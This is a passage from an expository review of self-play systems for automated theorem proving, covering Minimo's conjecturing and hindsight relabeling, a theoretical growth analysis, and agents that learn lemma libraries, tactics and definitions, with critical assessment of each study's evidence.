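Minimo measures how hard a theorem is by how unlikely its proof is under the current policy. If a proof has three steps, to which the policy gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the proof's likelihood is their product, 0.01, and its log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of that, about −4.6. If training later raises the three probabilities to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the log-likelihood rises to about −0.7 and the same theorem counts as much easier. Poesia and colleagues found that the log-likelihood correlates with the number of search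 iterations needed to find the proof.

Minimo then divides the proofs into three classes by comparing them with the last batch of conjectures. The least likely 10% count as hard, the most likely 50% as trivial, and the remaining 40% as easy. The network trains on the statements and their labels, and Minimo prompts it for hard statements to get new problems.

Because these classes are relative, nobody has to decide in advance how hard each round's problems should be. But every batch has a hardest tenth, even if all its proofs are short, so the label "hard" can't by itself keep the conjecturer from converging on easy problems.

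### Learning from failed searches

At the start of a run, Minimo proves only about 10–20% of a batch of 200 conjectures. Many of the others are false, and some are true but too hard for an untrained search. Minimo doesn't try to disprove conjectures, so the search runs out of time in both cases.

Hindsight relabeling recovers useful examples from these searches, as when a search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 reaches 2 + 1 = 3 instead. Forward actions derive this equation using only the equations for addition. The second equation gives s(s(0)) + s(0) = s(s(s(0)) + 0), and the first gives s(s(0)) + 0 = s(s(0)). Replacing s(s(0)) + 0 with s(s(0)) then gives s(s(0)) + s(0) = s(s(s(0))), or 2 + 1 = 3.

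Minimo finds the start of a relabeled proof by walking back up the search tree until it meets a backward action, because the search was working on a different goal before that point. It then deletes the steps that the new proof doesn't need. It keeps only goals it has never seen before, since searches rediscover facts such as 0 = 0 so often that they would otherwise fill the training data.

The relabeled proofs train the conjecturer as well as the prover. Minimo scores each new statement for difficulty and adds it to the true statements the conjecturer learns from. A single search can produce hundreds of new true statements, whereas a failed search without relabeling shows only that the search timed out on one statement.

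Ota and colleagues later used a similar method in propositional logic. Their agent builds proofs on a stack. It adds formulas to this list, and the inference rule removes them. Whenever exactly one formula remains on the stack, the agent treats it as a theorem and the actions so far as its proof, whatever the original goal was.

### Five rounds in three areas of mathematics

Poesia and colleagues ran Minimo on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory, the study of operations that can be undone, such as rotations. The method is the same in each area. To switch areas in the released code, a user names a different configuration file when starting the program.

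Each run consisted of five rounds of 200 conjectures, with up to 1,000 expansions per conjecture, or at most a million expansions per run. Poesia and colleagues repeated the runs with three random seeds. The computing took 288 GPU hours, or 12 days on one GPU, which is very little for research on language models.

To see whether the conjectures became harder, they computed the log-likelihood of the proofs from every round under the policy from each stage of training. For any fixed policy, the average generally fell from round to round in all three areas, so later conjectures were harder for that policy. The untrained policy is the most informative comparison because it is close to uniform. A uniform policy gives each of k options a probability of 1/k, so the log-likelihood depends only on the number of steps in the proof and the number of options at each step. A lower log-likelihood under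 this policy therefore means that the proofs had become longer, or passed through states with more options, or both.

The prover also improved. Later policies generally gave higher likelihoods to the proofs from a given round than earlier policies did, including proofs of conjectures that neither policy had trained on. Memorization alone therefore does not explain the gain. The gains shrank in the last rounds, but five rounds are too few to tell whether the prover was approaching a ceiling or would have kept improving more slowly.

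These averages include only conjectures that Minimo proved. They show that the problems it solved became harder, but not how many of its conjectures were false or too hard for it to prove.

Relabeling was necessary. Poesia and colleagues repeated the experiment without it and scored each round's conjectures under that round's policy. Ideally this score stays level, because the problems get harder as fast as the prover improves. Without relabeling, the score rose in all three areas until every conjecture the agent could prove was easy for it, and this did not reverse in later rounds.

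Poesia and colleagues attribute the collapse to a shortage of information. When 160 or more of the first 200 searches fail, the conjecturer gets few examples of true statements, and only ones that an untrained prover could prove. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison removed the relabeled examples from both the prover and the conjecturer. A run that removed them from only one would show which depends on them more.

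### Theorems from a textbook and a game

An agent can get better at the problems it sets itself without getting better at anything people care about. Poesia and colleagues therefore tested Minimo on human-written theorems it had not seen in training, with up to 2,000 expansions per theorem.

Minimo starts every proof from the axioms, so the researchers chose theorems that have reasonable proofs without lemmas. For logic, they took 35 theorems from Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics*. For arithmetic, they took ten levels from the introduction and the addition and multiplication sections of the Natural Number Game, which teaches people to write proofs in Lean. None of these levels relies on a lemma from an earlier level.

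The agents solved more of both sets as training went on, even though they practiced only on their own conjectures. The agent from the last round proved four logic theorems that no earlier agent had proved. One states that "if and only if" is commutative, and another that it is transitive. A third states that "A implies (B implies C)" follows from "(A and B) implies C". Its short proof assumes A, then assumes B, combines them into "A and B", and applies the given implication.

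The fourth derives ¬¬B from ¬¬(A → B) and ¬¬A. One proof assumes ¬B, then A, then A → B, each inside the previous assumption. The last two give B, which contradicts ¬B. This rules out A → B, which contradicts ¬¬(A → B). That rules out A, which contradicts ¬¬A and so proves ¬¬B. A search has to make all three assumptions before it finds any sign of progress.

In arithmetic, only the final agent proved this theorem:

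s(n) + m = s(n + m), for all n and m

The prover has to choose the right variable for the induction. The two equations for addition apply only if the second number is 0 or a successor. Induction on n begins with s(0) + m = s(0 + m), where the second number is the variable m, so neither equation applies and the prover needs a further induction.

Induction on m works. For m = 0, the first equation turns s(n) + 0 into s(n), and it turns s(n + 0) into s(n) as well. For the inductive case, suppose that s(n) + k = s(n + k) for some k. Then:

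s(n) + s(k) = s(s(n) + k), by the second equation

s(s(n) + k) = s(s(n + k)), by the supposition

s(n + s(k)) = s(s(n + k)), by the second equation inside s

Both sides of the goal equal s(s(n + k)), which completes the proof.

Minimo's proof takes 12 steps in the inductive case, compared with 7 in a human-written version. Both are longer than the three lines above because Peano uses a separate step to introduce each variable or assumption and to do each rewrite. The five extra steps don't affect the proof's correctness, but longer proofs are harder for a search to find.

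This theorem is also one of the two lemmas used in the induction proof of a + b = b + a, but Minimo can't store it for that proof.

The results are evidence that a prover can learn skills that carry over to human mathematics by practicing on problems it makes itself. But the test problems were few and elementary. Only ten were arithmetic theorems, so solving one more would change the success rate there by ten percentage points. Poesia and colleagues describe the evidence as small in scale. Because of the theorems they chose, the test also can't show what happens when a theorem's natural proof depends on many earlier results.

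### Longer statements instead of deeper ones

Poesia and colleagues say Minimo's main limitation is that its library stays fixed, so theorems whose proofs are long without lemmas are soon out of reach. The conjecturer still has to produce harder problems, which it mostly does by writing longer and more complicated statements.

In group theory, for example, every group has an identity element e, with a · e = a for every a. Proving (a · e) · e = a takes two uses of that axiom, proving ((a · e) · e) · e = a takes three, and so on. If the policy gives the right step a probability of one half each time, every extra e halves the likelihood of the proof, so the statement counts as harder. Once the policy has learned the step well, the conjecturer can restore the difficulty by adding more copies of e.

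A short statement about groups, by comparison, is that if a · a = e for every a, then a · b = b · a for all a and b. The proof starts with (a · b) · (a · b) = e, which holds because a · b is an element of the group. Multiplying both sides by a on the left and by b on the right turns the right side into a · b. The left side becomes a · a · b · a · b · b, which reduces to b · a because a · a = e and b · b = e.

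Mathematicians would find the second statement more valuable, since it connects two properties that look unrelated. Minimo's difficulty score depends only on the probability of the proof, so it could rate a long enough string of identity elements as highly. The relabeled examples don't correct this, because they are whatever statements a search happened to reach.

Without new definitions, statements are also longer. A person who has defined "square" can write "the product of two squares is a square", but without that definition the same fact has to be written with every root: if a = c × c and b = d × d, then a × b = (c × d) × (c × d). If a concept rests on several others, every theorem about it would have to spell them all out. The conjecturer may write at most 150 tokens, so some theorems that are short in a textbook are too long for it to propose.

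If Minimo kept its theorems, it would run into a second limitation. Peano lists every legal action at every state, which becomes very slow when the library is large. For instance, a lemma about two numbers could apply to any pair of numbers in the state, so 20 numbers would allow 400 versions of that lemma. The program might spend most of its time listing actions.

Poesia and colleagues therefore think that a prover of this kind would need to learn premise selection as well as conjecturing and proving. They suggest that solving both problems might produce an agent whose progress depends only on computing power. *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics* addresses the first problem by adding reusable lemmas to Minimo's loop.

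### Self-play as a walk between theorems

Chen and Li studied mathematically whether such a loop can keep finding new theorems. They treat theorems as points in a graph, where an edge joins two theorems only if every prover in a given class has similar success rates on both. A prover's success rate on a theorem is the probability that its attempted proof is correct.

Their own example of such a graph uses discrete logarithms. A discrete logarithm is the exponent that turns one number into another when numbers wrap around. In a small version, the numbers are remainders after division by 23. One theorem is "some power of 2 leaves remainder 9", and its proof is the exponent 5, because 2^5 = 32, which leaves remainder 9. Doubling the target gives a neighboring theorem, "some power of 2 leaves remainder 18", whose proof is the exponent 6. A prover that can solve one can solve the other by doubling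 or halving the target and adjusting the exponent by one. There are 11 such theorems, and the edges join them in a ring.

The theoretical loop starts with theorems whose proofs are known. The prover trains on them until its success rate is at least p on nearly all of them. The conjecturer then moves from each theorem to a random neighbor. Success rates on neighbors differ by at most p/2, so the prover's success rate is still at least p/2 on nearly all the new theorems. The prover attempts them repeatedly, a checker verifies the proofs, and the newly proved theorems become the next training set.

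If p is 0.8, the success rate on a neighbor is at least 0.4, and ten independent attempts would all fail less than 1% of the time. The prover therefore reaches difficult theorems through a series of small changes, each producing a theorem about as hard as one it can already prove.

Whether this produces many theorems depends on the shape of the graph. Chen and Li require it to be infinite and well connected, in the sense that every finite set of theorems has many edges leading out of it. For a conjecturer that picks each neighbor with equal probability, the condition is that some constant κ satisfies

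(total number of neighbors, counted theorem by theorem) ≤ κ × (number of edges leaving the set)

for every finite set. They prove that the number of theorems within the prover's ability after t rounds is then at least

C × ((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t)

where C is a constant that depends on the starting theorems, and ε is the share of the training distribution that the prover may fail to learn. This grows exponentially if ε is less than 1/(2κ²).

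A tree in which every theorem has three neighbors meets the condition with κ = 3. A set of n theorems in this tree has 3n neighbors by this count, and more than n edges always lead out of the set. For this tree, the prover has to learn more than about 94% of each training distribution. If it learns 99%, the guaranteed number of theorems grows by about 10% per round and reaches roughly 12,000 times its initial value after 100 rounds.

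A long chain of theorems fails the condition. A stretch of 1,000 consecutive theorems has 2,000 neighbors by the same count, but only two edges lead out of it, one at each end. A random walk along a chain also keeps turning back, so after 100 steps it is typically only about ten places from its start. The ring of discrete logarithms has the same weakness, so it illustrates the graph but not the exponential growth.

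Even in a well-connected graph, the loop loses some samples in every round. In the worst case, it loses a fraction ε of the remaining samples each time, so the number of starting samples needed to reach round t grows in proportion to (1/(1 − ε))^t. Reaching round 100 takes about 2.7 times as many starting samples as it would with no losses if ε = 0.01, and about 170 times as many if ε = 0.05.

### Many theorems with few ideas

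A prover could prove exponentially many theorems without proving any deep ones. The new theorems could all be arithmetic exercises of increasing length, or variations on a · e = a. STP filters out inelegant conjectures to limit this problem, and Chen and Li propose measuring how varied a prover's knowledge is.

Chen and Li's measure counts the theorems within a small number of edges, τ, of something the prover already knows. They interpret these as the theorems the prover could solve with τ steps of reasoning, each reducing the problem to a neighboring one. Suppose there are two clusters of theorems with few links between them, and two provers each know six theorems. A prover whose six are spread across both clusters can reach many more theorems in a single step than one whose six all lie in the same cluster, which mostly reaches others in that cluster.

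Counting this set directly would be hard, so they also define a diversity score for the training problems. The score measures how widely a random walk spreads in τ steps when it starts from the distribution of those problems. If every theorem in the graph has the same number of neighbors and the walk ends up spread evenly over k of the N theorems, the score is k/N, so an even spread over the whole graph scores 1. A high score guarantees that a well-trained prover has many theorems within τ steps.

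Chen and Li use the score to improve the conjecturer. It compares where random walks from the different neighbors would go and favors neighbors whose walks overlap little, instead of picking one at random. Walks from a cluster of near-copies all go to much the same places, so the whole cluster counts for about as much as a single option. A link to another cluster gets much more weight because it leads somewhere else. A neural network can learn these comparisons by placing theorems with similar walks close together.

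Chen and Li prove that the improved conjecturer explores faster on one special family of clustered graphs. Suppose each cluster has 1,000 theorems, all linked to one another, and each theorem has four links to other clusters. A random conjecturer leaves its cluster on about 0.4% of steps, while the improved one, which looks one step ahead, leaves on about 80%. Chen and Li expect a similar advantage on other clustered graphs but have not proved it.

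This would help if Minimo's conjecturer is stuck in a cluster of similar statements that has links to better mathematics. It may not help if the dull region is also vast and well connected. For example, joining any theorem to other easy truths with "and" produces endless branching statements that are about as easy to prove as the original. A graph of such statements could satisfy the connectivity condition. The number of theorems and the diversity score would then both grow exponentially while the prover learned nothing of interest, because the score measures how much of the graph is reachable and counts every theorem equally.

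### What the growth theorem assumes about provers

The theorem guarantees growth for an idealized loop, and a real system might violate its assumptions in several ways. For example, the connectivity condition might not hold. Chen and Li assume it but do not prove it for arithmetic, group theory or Mathlib. Minimo's results don't show whether it holds either, because five rounds of increasing difficulty are consistent with both exponential growth and much slower growth.

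The definition of an edge is also strict, because two theorems must be similarly hard for every prover in the class. If the class includes a flexible neural network that could memorize the proof of one theorem and fail on its neighbor, there is no edge between the two. With enough such cases, the graph becomes disconnected. Chen and Li say only that the assumption is conceivable for some classes of provers. They also assume that the conjecturer can list a theorem's neighbors, but a real conjecturer has to learn which changes to a statement keep it within the prover's reach.

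The most important assumption for the question of libraries is that the number of training examples needed to learn a new set of theorems depends on the class of provers and the accuracy required, but not on the length of the proofs. Each attempt at a proof counts as one call to the prover, whether the proof has ten steps or ten million. This leaves out the effort of writing long proofs, which matters most for Minimo because its proofs have to get longer as it moves away from the axioms. The theorem can't show that a prover without lemmas would keep growing, because it assumes that the prover can keep learning proofs of any length.

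Chen and Li list two further simplifications. Their conjecturer follows the same random walk throughout, while a realistic one, like Minimo's, would adapt to what is hard for the current prover. Their conjecturer also works from one theorem at a time, so it can't combine "X implies Y" and "Y implies Z" to propose "X implies Z". Combining earlier results this way is much of what a library of lemmas is for.

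## Agents that build their own library of lemmas

An agent that stores some of its results can build on them, which Minimo cannot do. But each stored result adds an option to the search, so the agent has to choose which to keep. Researchers have tried several ways to automate that choice.

### Tactics from school algebra

In *Peano*, Poesia and Goodman (2022) introduced the environment that Minimo later used and trained an agent in it to solve school algebra. The exercises came from five sections of Khan Academy, a teaching website, and ranged from evaluating expressions such as 10 × (5 − 2) to solving two-step equations such as 3x − 1 = 2. The agent was not a bare-axiom prover, because people supplied the problems and the axioms included facts that Minimo would have to prove, such as a + b = b + a. But the agent saw no worked solutions, so it searched for its own and trained on the ones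 it found.

With no way to store results, the agent learned to solve everything in the first two sections, but in the later sections it solved only trivial equations such as x + 0 = 10. Solving an equation like x + 1 = 2 from the axioms takes nine steps, and an agent choosing steps at random would find a solution about once in a trillion attempts.

Poesia and Goodman then let the agent form tactics, short programs that carry out several steps as one action. The agent looks through its past solutions for pairs of segments that apply the same axioms in the same order, and replaces whatever differs between them with parameters. One of its tactics applies the axiom a + 0 = a and uses the result to simplify another equation, which turns "answer = x + 0" into "answer = x". The agent gives each candidate a score:

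u = m × (k − 1) / p

Here k is the number of actions in the tactic, m is the number of segments in past solutions that it could replace, and p is the number of parameters. Each replacement saves k − 1 actions. A two-action tactic that fits 30 segments and has two parameters scores 15, and a five-action tactic that fits 12 segments and has three parameters scores 16. The agent keeps every tactic that scores above a threshold, rewrites its old solutions to use them, and trains on the shortened versions.

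With tactics, the agent eventually solved the problems in all five sections. At one point in training it had 18 tactics and could solve a one-step equation in three actions: change both sides by the same number, simplify one side, then simplify the other. Random choices would now find the solution about once in 780,000 attempts, over a million times more often than before. Each step now had roughly 92 options on average instead of 22, but the solution was still much easier to find by chance because it took three steps instead of nine.

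The comparison is good evidence that reuse helps, because both agents had the same problems, axioms and learning method. But it doesn't show how much of the gain came from shorter solutions, because a tactic also hides its intermediate results, which leaves fewer objects for later actions to combine.

The tactics also implied an order for the problems. Some tactics call others, so one problem comes before another if its solution depends on only some of the tactics that the other's solution depends on. Poesia and Goodman sorted the training problems this way, and the result was significantly closer to Khan Academy's order than a random order was, even though the agent had met the problems in random order. They then trained a second agent on the sorted problems without giving it the first agent's tactics, and it learned faster, most clearly in the last section. A human library might similarly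 help a prover by showing which results to learn first, apart from the lemmas it contains.

A tactic leaves an agent with fewer decisions to make during a search, but the computer still carries out every step, and the tactic proves nothing new. For example, an agent might form a tactic that proves n² > 0 for any particular nonzero number n, whereas a lemma would state the result once for all nonzero numbers. Poesia and Goodman's agent could learn such a tactic, but it had no way to learn the lemma.

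### Adding lemmas to Minimo's loop

UseFor, the extension of Minimo in *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics*, rates a theorem by whether later proofs reuse it and by how much more likely it makes those proofs.

The two criteria can conflict, because a lemma can make a proof shorter but harder to find. Suppose a proof has eight steps and the policy gives each a probability of 1/2, so the likelihood of the whole proof is 1/256. A lemma replaces five of the steps with one. If the policy gives that step a probability of 1/4, the likelihood rises to 1/32. If the policy gives it a probability of only 1/100, the likelihood falls to 1/800.

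UseFor trained a model from scratch in arithmetic, propositional logic and group theory. The evaluation based intrinsic usefulness on how often proofs used the lemmas, and extrinsic usefulness on a language model's judgment. By both measures, the trained model produced many useful theorems.

Counting how often lemmas are used guards against a library that looks impressive but is rarely used. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) found that reuse was extremely infrequent in two language-model systems whose higher reported accuracy had been attributed to learned libraries. But an agent that invents its own problems can inflate the count. If its conjectures about groups are full of redundant identity elements, it will constantly use a lemma for deleting them. The language model's judgment is less open to this problem, but it brings human taste into the evaluation. Neither measure tests whether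 the lemmas let an agent prove human theorems that Minimo could not.

### Proof search on a stack

Ota and colleagues tested their agent's lemmas on human theorems. The agent works in a Hilbert system, a logic with several axioms and very few rules of inference. This one has three axioms, labelled Ax1, Ax2 and Ax3, and one rule, modus ponens (MP).

At the start, the agent has four possible actions. Three of them put an axiom on top of the stack. The fourth applies modus ponens to the top two formulas: the top one must have the form X → Y, the one below must match X, and Y replaces both. To match them, the program uses unification, which finds the most general way to fill in the variables so that two formulas become identical. The proof of A → A takes five actions:

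| Action | Stack afterwards, from bottom to top |
|---|---|
| Ax1 | A → (B → A) |
| Ax1 | A → (B → A); C → (D → C) |
| Ax2 | A → (B → A); C → (D → C); (E → (F → G)) → ((E → F) → (E → G)) |
| MP | A → (B → A); (C → D) → (C → C) |
| MP | A → A |

The first use of modus ponens matches E → (F → G) with C → (D → C), so E and G become C, and F becomes D. The second matches C → D with A → (B → A), so C becomes A, and D becomes B → A. A person writing this proof by hand has to think of substituting B → A. Unification finds that substitution automatically, so the agent only has to choose among a few actions instead of infinitely many versions of each axiom.

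The agent keeps a list of goals, called the goal buffer, and adds every theorem it reaches, meaning any formula left alone on the stack. At first it fills the buffer by acting at random. After that, it picks a goal from the buffer uniformly at random, and a small Transformer chooses actions based on the goal and the current stack. The agent discards its training examples after each round but keeps the buffer.

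Training runs for six generations, each with 25 rounds of 8,192 attempts. At the end of a generation, the program promotes some theorems from the buffer to lemmas. Each lemma becomes a new action that puts the theorem on the stack in one step, as the first three actions do for axioms. Ota and colleagues added 20 lemmas after the first generation, then 10, 5, 2, 1 and finally none, for 38 in all.

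### How the agent chooses its lemmas

The program first removes theorems that are special cases of others. For example, it would drop (A → B) → (A → B), because that is A → A with A → B substituted for A.

It then ranks the rest by how reliably the current policy can prove them again. If the agent has attempted a theorem n times as a goal and succeeded m times, the estimate is

(m + 1) / (n + 2)

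and the theorems with the lowest estimates become lemmas. The added constants stop the program from reading too much into a few failures. A theorem that failed on its only attempt gets 1/3, while one that failed on all 50 attempts gets 1/52, although the raw success rate is zero for both.

Storing such a theorem is meant to save a difficult search, because the agent has already found a proof but can't count on finding it again. However, the ranking doesn't check whether any other proof needs the theorem. An odd formula that the agent once reached by luck would also rank highly, unless it was a special case of another theorem. UseFor's criteria test for usefulness more directly.

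### What the growing library made possible

The agent found tens of thousands of theorems. Ota and colleagues did not report a control run without the growing library, but their settings show that an agent without lemmas could not have found as many.

Each attempt stops after seven actions. A proof that uses k axioms needs k − 1 applications of modus ponens, so seven actions allow at most four axioms. There are 3 complete sequences with one axiom, 9 with two, 54 with three and 405 with four. The first generation can therefore find at most 471 theorems, however well it trains. With 20 lemmas added to the axioms, there are about 1.4 million sequences, and with 38 there are about 14 million.

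Lemmas also let short proofs replace long ones. A theorem from the first generation rests on up to four uses of axioms. A second-generation proof can combine four such theorems, so it can rest on up to 16 uses, and the limit quadruples with each generation. By the sixth generation, a seven-action proof could replace one that would take up to 8,191 actions without lemmas. The program also trains a new network for each generation, because the set of actions has changed, so longer training of a single policy can't explain the later generations' progress.

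The seven-action limit was a choice, though, and it may make the library look more necessary than it is. An agent without lemmas that could take 15 actions would have about 3.1 million complete sequences to explore, which is more than enough for tens of thousands of theorems. A fair control would give this agent the same total compute as the library-building agent and compare the human-written theorems each one proved.

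Ota and colleagues checked the agent's theorems against 30 problems from Kleene's textbook, taken from the set that Poesia and colleagues had assembled for Minimo. The agent had discovered nine of them (30%). GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, solved seven (about 23%) at high reasoning effort with one try at each problem. The two figures measure different things, because the agent made over a million attempts in total and a problem counted if its statement was among the theorems found. Ota and colleagues use the GPT results to show that the problems are hard in this proof system, and say they don't claim that their method is generally better than the best language models.

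GPT-4o and the GPT-5 variants also solved more of the 30 problems when Ota and colleagues listed the lemmas in the prompt. This is better evidence of usefulness than a high reuse count, because the models that benefited had no part in choosing the lemmas. However, with 30 problems and one try at each, a single extra success changes the rate by more than three percentage points. Ota and colleagues also did not compare their lemmas with the same number of human lemmas, or with theorems picked at random from the buffer, so it isn't clear how much the method of selection contributed.

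### A lemma that no textbook would need

Ota and colleagues describe three problems that GPT-5 solved only when it had the lemmas:

A → (¬A → B)

(A → B) → ((B → C) → (A → C))

¬((A → B) → ¬(B → A)) → (B → A)

The last looks obscure because it spells out "if and only if". It means that if A and B are equivalent, then B implies A. Five of the agent's lemmas appear in the three proofs. Every one of them has a seven-action proof from the axioms:

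| Lemma | Formula | A proof from the axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Thm1 | ¬A → (A → B) | Ax1 Ax3 Ax1 MP Ax2 MP MP |
| Thm2 | (A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C))) | Ax2 Ax1 Ax1 MP Ax2 MP MP |
| Thm3 | (A → B) → ((C → A) → (C → B)) | Ax1 Ax2 Ax1 MP Ax2 MP MP |
| Thm4 | (¬A → ¬(B → (C → B))) → A | Ax1 Ax1 MP Ax3 Ax2 MP MP |
| Thm5 | ((A → (B → C)) → (((A → B) → (A → C)) → D)) → ((A → (B → C)) → D) | Ax2 Ax1 MP Ax2 Ax2 MP MP |

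All five were therefore within reach of the first generation, only one layer above the axioms. These examples show that a shallow library is useful, but they aren't evidence that lemmas built on other lemmas helped GPT-5.

Thm1 is the familiar principle that anything follows from a contradiction. Thm2, which does not appear among the human-written problems, is the second axiom with an extra assumption, D, inserted in the middle. A mathematician would see little point in stating it, since adding an assumption to something already proved makes it weaker.

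It is useful because of how proofs work in this system. The goal A → (¬A → B) is almost Thm1, but has its two assumptions in the opposite order. One proof that uses both lemmas is:

Ax1 Thm1 Thm2 MP Ax2 MP MP

The first use of modus ponens gives D → ((¬A → A) → (¬A → B)). The second axiom then distributes D across the implication, giving (D → (¬A → A)) → (D → (¬A → B)). The first axiom has an instance A → (¬A → A), so D becomes A and the result is the goal. Without Thm2, the same route would take nine actions, because the agent would have to apply the second axiom and then use the first to add the spare assumption. Thm2 reduces this to seven, which is the agent's limit.

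A person would avoid this problem by assuming A, then assuming ¬A, and deriving B from the contradiction. Minimo can make such assumptions too, using its intro action. The Hilbert system has no equivalent, so its proofs have to include each assumption in the formulas themselves. Thm2 helps handle these embedded assumptions and would be nearly useless elsewhere.

Thm2 is therefore modest evidence against the idea that a prover needs the lemmas humans chose. An agent can find lemmas that suit its own proof system better than a textbook's would. But Thm2 is a small variation on an axiom, and its absence from a list of 30 problems doesn't show that nobody had thought of it.

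The larger gap is that Ota and colleagues tested only one system of propositional logic, where the agent's lemmas need neither induction nor statements about all numbers. They name first-order logic and set theory as possible next steps. A library built by the same method might grow much more slowly in those systems, since useful theorems could be many more steps from the axioms.

### Which theorems are worth keeping

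In the master's thesis *Learning the intrinsic value of theorems* (Chalmers University of Technology), Vallander (2026) measured how much the choice of lemmas matters when their number stays the same, which none of these experiments did. Vallander tested this in propositional logic and in a form of arithmetic without induction.

Vallander's program has no goals. It applies an inference rule to known theorems picked at random. To tell good results from bad, Vallander defined a "beautiful" theorem as one that is short, contains nothing already known, and uses many different symbols for its length. The score is the number of distinct symbols divided by the total number, with all variables counting as the same symbol. The theorem "false if and only if not true" has four symbols, all different, so it scores 1. The axiom A → (B → A) scores 2/5.

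A theorem has intrinsic value if it helps to derive beautiful ones. Its value is

I(T) = α × (sum over T's children of beauty + I)

where the children are the theorems that the program derived directly from T. The constant α, between 0 and 1, controls how much credit passes back from later descendants. At α = 1, a beautiful great-grandchild counts as much as a beautiful child. At α = 0.001, it counts a millionth as much. An older criterion, in TPTP's *Usefulness*, looks only at direct children, and takes the fraction of them that are interesting. It rates the set-theory fact that the union of X with itself is X as useful, and X = X as seldom useful.

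Vallander then started new runs with 2,000 theorems from earlier runs, chosen in different ways. Each new run generated a million theorems. The table gives the average number of beautiful theorems these runs found.

| Basis for choosing the 2,000 theorems | Propositional logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic value, α = 0.001 | 14,656 | 11,582 |
| Intrinsic value, α = 0.5 | 7,688 | 7,288 |
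| Intrinsic value, α = 1 | 2,268 | 3,142 |
| Beauty | 5,109 | 268 |
| Shortness | 2,519 | 3,189 |
| Random choice | 3,921 | 1,091 |

For a library of fixed size, the choice of theorems changed the results by a factor of up to about 40. Choosing the most beautiful theorems in arithmetic was worse than choosing at random, perhaps because the list was full of theorems that help prove little else, such as "1 divides t" and "0 is not a successor". The best lists contained plainer, more useful facts, such as s + t = t + s and the rule that two numbers are equal if their successors are. So a library chosen only for beauty could be a poor one for proving more theorems.

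No theorem acted as a breakthrough that led to many valuable results many steps later, though Vallander had expected some to. Giving more credit to distant descendants generally made the choice worse. This is only weak evidence that no such theorems exist, because the program records just one set of parents for each theorem, even if several derivations lead to it, and Vallander suspects there were too few theorems for a clear signal.

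Neural networks learned to recognize intrinsic value from a theorem's structure alone, with an accuracy of 79–82%, compared with 50% for guessing. The true accuracy may be lower, because Vallander balanced the data by repeating the valuable theorems about three times each, apparently before setting aside the test examples. If so, many test examples also appeared in training. In propositional logic, using a network to choose both which theorems to store and which to build on still raised the average number of beautiful theorems per run from 2,992 to 15,904, or from 1,761 to 7,660 counting only unique theorems.

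All these numbers depend on a human-written definition of beauty, which many pointless theorems satisfy. Vallander reports that the program still produced countless theorems like "if 1 + 1 = 3, then 2 + 2 = 5", which is true and fairly varied in its symbols but of no interest.

### Inventing definitions as well

The agents described so far store tactics or theorems, but not new definitions. The agent of Ota and colleagues has "and", "or" and "if and only if" only as human abbreviations, which the program expands before the network sees them. "A if and only if B" becomes

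((A → B) → ((B → A) → ⊥)) → ⊥

where ⊥ stands for falsehood. The agent can't add abbreviations of its own.

*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces Fermat, an environment in which an agent can add definitions. Fermat has nine rules for making new definitions from old ones and four for making conjectures. One rule applies a function repeatedly, another adds "there exists", and another counts how many inputs satisfy a condition. Z3, a standard automated prover, tries to prove or disprove the conjectures, so the agent learns what to explore but not how to prove it.

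Agents in Fermat that started with only zero, the successor function and equality reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the function that counts a number's divisors. The rules make each of these a short step from the one before. Repeating the successor function gives addition, and repeating addition gives multiplication. A number x divides y if there is a z with y = x × z, and counting the values of x that divide y gives the number of divisors of y. The agents reached the primes, which are the numbers with exactly two divisors, only when they started with addition, multiplication and divisibility already defined.

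Few of the available definitions lead to useful results, so the agent needs a measure of how interesting each one is. Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write short programs that score each definition or theorem, and kept improving the programs that led to the best results. This method still depends on human knowledge, because the language model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and results counted as good when they matched one of 180 definitions, conjectures and theorems from a number theory textbook.

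The textbook list probably mattered more. The table shows the average number of matches in a 60-second run for two of the starting points that Tsoukalas and colleagues used.

| Measure of interest | From zero, successor and equality | From basic arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 4.68 | 4.44 |
| Fewest construction steps | 8.23 | 8.55 |
| Programs from GPT-4o, without further selection | 5.26 | 6.46 |
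| Best programs after repeated selection | 10.23 | 22.41 |
| The same, with a library of reusable subroutines | 9.62 | 23.98 |

The criteria for interestingness that GPT-4o generated on its own did little better than chance, and worse than simply preferring definitions that take few steps to build. The large gains came from repeatedly selecting programs by how well they matched the textbook. Even so, the best result was about 24 of the 180 entries, or 13%.

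The last row adds a library that stores pieces of the scoring programs rather than mathematics. Every eight rounds, the language model looked for useful subroutines in the best programs and saved them for reuse. From the barest starting point, the version with a library produced good programs sooner, but its progress then levelled off and the version without one overtook it. Results varied enough between runs that the final difference may be due to chance. Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute the plateau to the language model's difficulty in writing programs that differed from the subroutines already in the library.

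The agents were much better at finding definitions than at finding the textbook's conjectures, perhaps because there are fewer correct ways to state a conjecture. They also had trouble using what they found. Many later entries on the list depend on prime numbers, but by the time an agent had defined primes, its collection of definitions and theorems had grown so large that it rarely found anything valuable to do with them.

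## Human choices that remain in axioms-only experiments

Tsoukalas and colleagues use an explicit human standard in Fermat, where they reward an agent only for reaching items on a list of well-known mathematics. Minimo and the agent of Ota and colleagues train without such a list, but people still wrote their axioms, decided how the search could use those axioms, and chose the theorems that tested the result.

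### What comes with Minimo's axioms

In an appendix, Poesia and colleagues list the axioms for Minimo's three theories. For propositional logic, the agent starts with the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if and only if", each with introduction and elimination rules. Introduction rules are for proving statements that contain the connective, and elimination rules are for drawing conclusions from them. For example, the introduction rule for "and" turns a proof of A and a proof of B into a proof of "A and B". Gentzen devised rules of this kind in the 1930s to match how mathematicians actually reason.

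The axioms also carry hand-written marks, #forward and #backward, which determine whether the search uses each axiom to add new facts or to replace the goal. For example, with 20 facts available, running the rule for "and" forward could form 400 new statements, nearly all of them useless, whereas the backward rule would apply only when the goal was an "and" statement. People who write these marks use their experience of how proofs usually go to guide the search.

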